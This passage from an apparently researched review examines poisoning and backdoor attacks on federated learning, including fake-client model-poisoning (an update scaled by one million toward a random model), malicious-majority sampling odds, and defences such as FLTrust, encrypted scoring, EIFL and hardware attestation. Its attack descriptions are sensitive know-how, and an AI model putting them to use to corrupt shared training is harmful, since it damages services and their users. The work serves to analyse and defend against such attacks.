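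One paper by four researchers puts the realistic share of malicious clients at no more than 0.01% if the attacker breaks into devices and sends arbitrary updates, and 0.1% if it only tampers with training data. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of attacks. Two of the researchers worked at Google, so they knew federated learning systems well but also had an interest in those systems' reputation.

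In most of Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests with 1% malicious clients, attacks on robust rules reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Limiting the length of updates worked about as well as more complex rules. Plain averaging did worse, with accuracy on handwritten characters falling from 83.4% to 73.4% when 0.01% of clients were malicious. They still call averaging highly robust, although elsewhere they describe a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% as significant for a commercial service. If their limits on the malicious share are right, a large phone service needs to cap update length but has little reason to collect reference data against untargeted attacks. Their tests do not cover backdoors.

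### Fake clients

An attacker can also invent clients instead of hijacking them. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, point out that free software can emulate many Android devices on one computer, and that the attacker fully controls each of them. Their fake clients have no data and know only the models that the server sends out. The attacker picks a random, useless model $w'$, and in every round each fake client sends

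$$g_i = \lambda\,(w' - w)$$

with $\lambda$ set to one million. All the fake clients therefore pull towards the same useless model throughout training.

In simulations with 1,000 genuine clients, ten fake ones reduced FedAvg to random guessing. On shopping records, 100 fake clients (9% of the total) lowered the accuracy of the trimmed mean by 32%, and 250 (20%) lowered it by 49%, even though the server knew how many clients were fake. Cao and Gong did not test FLTrust, which they had both helped to design. This attack would probably achieve little against it, because FLTrust's rescaling would cancel the attack's factor of one million, and a pull towards a random model should be almost at a right angle to $g_0$. However, the multi-round attack that broke FLTrust on digit images also used fake clients.

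Cao and Gong did not attack a real service or give prices, so their results do not show that emulated phones would pass a large company's checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume they would not, and say a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its security before deploying federated learning.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, reconcile the two positions by distinguishing between services. They expect an attacker to compromise less than 1% of clients in well-protected services such as Google's keyboard or Apple's Siri. Fake clients could exceed 10% where an app relies on insecure third-party software or a social network trains on its users' accounts. Mozaffari et al. also describe a hybrid attacker who hijacks a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to estimate what honest updates look like.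 Such an estimate would also help fake clients choose their trust scores under FLTrust.

Jiang and colleagues justify testing FedGuard with 90% malicious clients by claiming that over 90% of registered accounts on certain mobile operating systems may already be compromised. They cite Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2019), *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations*, but its abstract gives a figure for fake accounts, not compromised ones. It describes a system that WeChat, a Chinese social network, runs every day on new registrations. The system flags about 40% of them as fake, and over 96% of the flagged accounts really are fake.

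The WeChat figure is the share of new registrations that are fake, on an app rather than an operating system. It doesn't measure how many of all accounts are fake or how many are compromised. If WeChat blocks the accounts it flags, the share of fake accounts among active users could be far lower. The figure does show that fake accounts are registered on a huge scale, but an attacker would still have to turn those accounts into clients that can take part in training.

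None of these works measures the share of clients that are malicious in a running federated-learning service, and newer papers also start from assumptions. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attackers break into military devices on a battlefield, while *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) assumes that every client follows the protocol.

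### Federations of institutions

In a group of hospitals or banks, the operator knows every member, unlike in a phone service. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider groups of up to 100 institutions that all take part in every round. They found that tampering with training data had no effect on such a group, even with plain averaging. They also think direct tampering with updates is unlikely, since the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software.

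These defences work best when clients are compromised independently. If each of ten hospitals had a 5% chance of a breach, the chance that five or more were breached would be about 0.006%. But if all ten used training software from one supplier, and that supplier had a 5% chance of a breach, the chance that all ten were compromised at once would be 5%. A shared supplier is therefore a more plausible cause of a malicious majority than separate breaches. If the supplier is breached, there may be no honest clients left, and reference data can at best limit the damage.

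### A majority in a single round

Large services train with only a few clients at a time, so a malicious minority can form a majority by chance. If the server draws $m$ clients at random from a large population, the probability that at least half are malicious is

$$\sum_{k \ge m/2} \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k}$$

| Malicious share of all clients | 10 clients per round | 50 clients per round | 100 clients per round |
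|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | 3.3% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 9.8% | 2.7% |

If 30% of clients are malicious and each round samples ten, the median has no guarantee in about 150 of every 1,000 rounds, because at least half of the sampled clients are malicious. FLTrust has no such threshold, so sampling more malicious clients weakens it only gradually. Sampling 100 clients per round almost eliminates the rounds without a guarantee at this malicious share and needs no trusted data, but it increases the computation and communication in each round.

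The calculation assumes that every client is equally likely to be chosen, and fake clients can break this assumption by always being available. Suppose 10% of registered clients are fake and always online, while the rest are genuine phones that are online 10% of the time. Fake clients then make up $0.10/(0.10 + 0.09)$, or 53%, of the clients the server can choose from.

Shejwalkar and colleagues expect only a tiny share of clients to be malicious, in which case most rounds contain none. If the share is 0.01% and each round uses 50 clients, a malicious client appears in about 0.5% of rounds. Cao and Gong object that security is about the worst case, because under FedAvg a single malicious client chosen near the end of training can still ruin the model.

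### Scoring updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single one. In a common method, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If two clients hold 3 and 5 and agree on 7, they send 10 and −2, and the server still gets 8. Real systems do this for every parameter and add further random numbers in case a client drops out.

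The server cannot compute a client's trust score from a sum of client updates. It could form small groups and score each group's sum instead, but one malicious client can corrupt the sum for its whole group. With groups of five, only 17% of groups are entirely honest when 30% of clients are malicious, and only 3% when half are.

Encrypted scoring avoids this problem. Jiang and colleagues cite two designs that combine a robust rule with cryptography: FLOD (2021), which is meant for a dishonest majority, and RFLPA (2024), which works with secure aggregation. A simple version with two servers shows the principle. Each client scales its update to length 1 and splits it into two random-looking vectors that add up to it. For the update (0.6, 0.8), server A might receive (5.1, −2.3) and server B (−4.5, 3.1). (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so neither part reveals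 anything by itself.)

If the reference direction is (0.8, 0.6), server A computes the inner product of this direction with its part of the client's update and gets 2.70, while server B does the same with its part and gets −1.74. These add up to 0.96, the cosine similarity between the update and the reference. Each server then multiplies the parts it holds by the clients' trust scores and adds them up. The servers combine only these two totals, which gives the weighted sum that FLTrust uses.

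The servers must also check that each update has length 1. Otherwise, a malicious client could submit (60, 80), which would receive a score of 96 and far too much weight. This check requires a lot of communication because the squared length contains products of server A's secret numbers with server B's. In one standard technique, which uses random numbers prepared in advance, each server sends one masked number per parameter per client to the other server. For 100 clients and a network with 100,000 parameters, that is about 80 megabytes in each direction per round at eight bytes per number, or 160 gigabytes over 2,000 rounds. With 1,000 clients and 100 million parameters, it is 800 gigabytes in each direction per round. These figures exclude the work of preparing the random numbers.

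This version also reveals every client's score in each round. Because the servers choose the reference, they could use the update that a particular medical record would produce and see which clients score highly, which may suggest who holds that record. Keeping the scores secret is possible but requires further secure multiplications for every parameter. The weighted sum can also leak information. If only one client has a positive score, the sum reveals the direction of that client's update. An attacker who controls 90 of 100 clients and works with a server can subtract those clients' updates from the sum, so each honest client's update is hidden among only ten. If the two servers collude, they can reconstruct every client's update.

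Protected hardware avoids most of the cryptography. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, SEAR, in which clients check what program is running in a protected part of the server's processor, then send it their encrypted updates. The program could apply FLTrust's formula there using ordinary arithmetic. Clients would have to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of a second server.

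### Finding clean data when client data are private

Operators choose federated learning because they cannot collect the clients' data, which also makes it hard to build a representative reference dataset. The difficulty depends on the task. Photographs of everyday objects are easy to collect, and so is text for next-word prediction, because each next word supplies the correct answer. A lender's reference data, however, would need past loans with known outcomes, which only lenders have and which can take years to accumulate.

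Jiang and colleagues suggest manual labelling or open datasets as sources of reference data. An open dataset saves work, but an attacker may guess which one the server uses or may have poisoned it in advance. Asking clients to donate examples has the same weakness as DiverseFL, because fake clients can donate too. The operator could more safely recruit a small panel of people, check their identities and pay them for their data, but a small panel will still miss most rare cases.

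A federation of institutions is better placed to assemble trusted reference data, because each member could contribute a few records for the others to review. The members would still have to agree on how many records each contributes, since this affects whose updates receive the most weight. The operator might also need permission to pool this small sample.

These obstacles may help explain why companies have kept to simpler rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that plain averaging was the only rule used in real applications, and Mozaffari and colleagues repeated the claim in 2024.

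### A dishonest server

All the defences in the previous sections assume an honest server. A dishonest server can ignore the trust scores and send out any model. It can also follow FLTrust's formula exactly but choose reference data that favour certain clients. For example, if one bank in a group ran the server, it could fill the reference dataset with records of customers like its own.

Liao and colleagues' system, EIFL, lets clients check that the server has added up their updates correctly. The server first commits to a result. The clients then hash this result to get an unpredictable number, which they use to generate a random vector $v$. Each client reports the inner product of $v$ with its own update. If the server was honest, these values add up to the inner product of $v$ with the result it committed to.

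Suppose two clients hold (1, 2) and (3, 0), so the correct sum is (4, 2), and $v$ is (5, −1). The clients report 3 and 15, which add up to 18, the same as $v \cdot (4, 2)$. If the server returned (4, 3), the result would be 17 and the clients would notice. A server that knew $v$ in advance could return (5, 7), which also gives 18. The hash prevents this, because a different result produces a different $v$.

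The check fails if a client colludes with the server. The second client could report 14 instead of 15, and the false sum (4, 3) would pass. The effect is the same as if that client had sent (3, 1), so under plain averaging the attacker gains nothing new. Under FLTrust, the collusion would let an update into the model without a trust score. Liao and colleagues exclude such collusion from their threat model.

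EIFL also hides the finished model from the server, so the server cannot compute a reference update for the next round. Even if the server could see the model, clients would need to know $g_0$ to verify the trust scores, and publishing $g_0$ would help malicious clients imitate it. One possible solution is to run the scoring in protected hardware, which could prove that it used the agreed program and an approved dataset without revealing either the data or $g_0$. The clients would still have to trust whoever approved the dataset.

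### Limits on identities

An operator can also reduce the share of malicious clients before training begins by filtering out fake accounts. WeChat's system detects them on a large scale from their registration patterns, which tend to be synchronised and abnormal. If 40% of accounts are fake and a filter removes nine tenths of them, fake accounts make up about 6% of those that remain. If 90% are fake, the same filter leaves a pool that is still about 47% fake. Such filters also block real people. At 96% precision, up to 16,000 of every 400,000 flagged accounts could be genuine.

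Another option is to accept only clients with a secret key built into their hardware, which an emulator on an ordinary computer does not have. The attacker then has to obtain real devices. At $25 each, buying enough of them would cost:

| Honest clients | Cost of a 50% malicious share | Cost of a 90% malicious share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| 100,000 | $2.5 million | $22.5 million |
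| 1 billion | $25 billion | $225 billion |

Hardware keys therefore protect a large service well, but a determined competitor could still outnumber a small service's honest clients. The table excludes the cost of operating the devices, but an attacker who steals keys or hijacks existing devices might pay less than it shows.

### Checking how clients train

Zhang and colleagues go further by having the hardware check the training itself. Their system, Sentinel, puts a recorder in a protected part of each client's processor. The recorder logs the steps the training program runs and any improper changes to the data, settings or model parameters. It signs this log together with the update and a fresh number from the server, so a client cannot reuse an old report. The server accepts the update only if the log matches the expected program.

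On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, this lengthened training by about 9% to 20% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server took at most about 6 milliseconds to check each report, or roughly a minute for 10,000 clients.

In simulations with 100 clients, Sentinel kept the attack success rate at zero in every backdoor test. With FLTrust, the rate reached 49.5% on images of clothing when client data was skewed. Zhang and colleagues do not state what share of the clients was malicious, and all the attacks used the kind of tampering that the recorder is built to detect. One table also lists Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack as 88.5%, almost 20 points above every other method, which is probably an error. The measured overheads are therefore better evidence than the comparison with other defences.

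If the recorder works as intended, it can reject tampered updates without any reference data, whatever share of clients is malicious. But it checks only that the client ran the right program on the data it loaded. It does not check whether the data are correct, so a client that loads wrongly labelled images from the start passes. Sentinel also does not defend directly against physical attacks, which matters if the attacker owns the device.

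Attestation and reference data could therefore work together. A client that must run the prescribed program cannot reverse its update, multiply it by 100 or calculate it to exploit the server's formula. It can still flip labels or add a backdoor trigger to its images before training, so the server would still need FLTrust or a similar rule to limit the damage. In the sketch-recognition tests, where malicious clients altered their data in this way, FLTrust largely blocked the backdoor when half of the clients were malicious, but not when all of them were.
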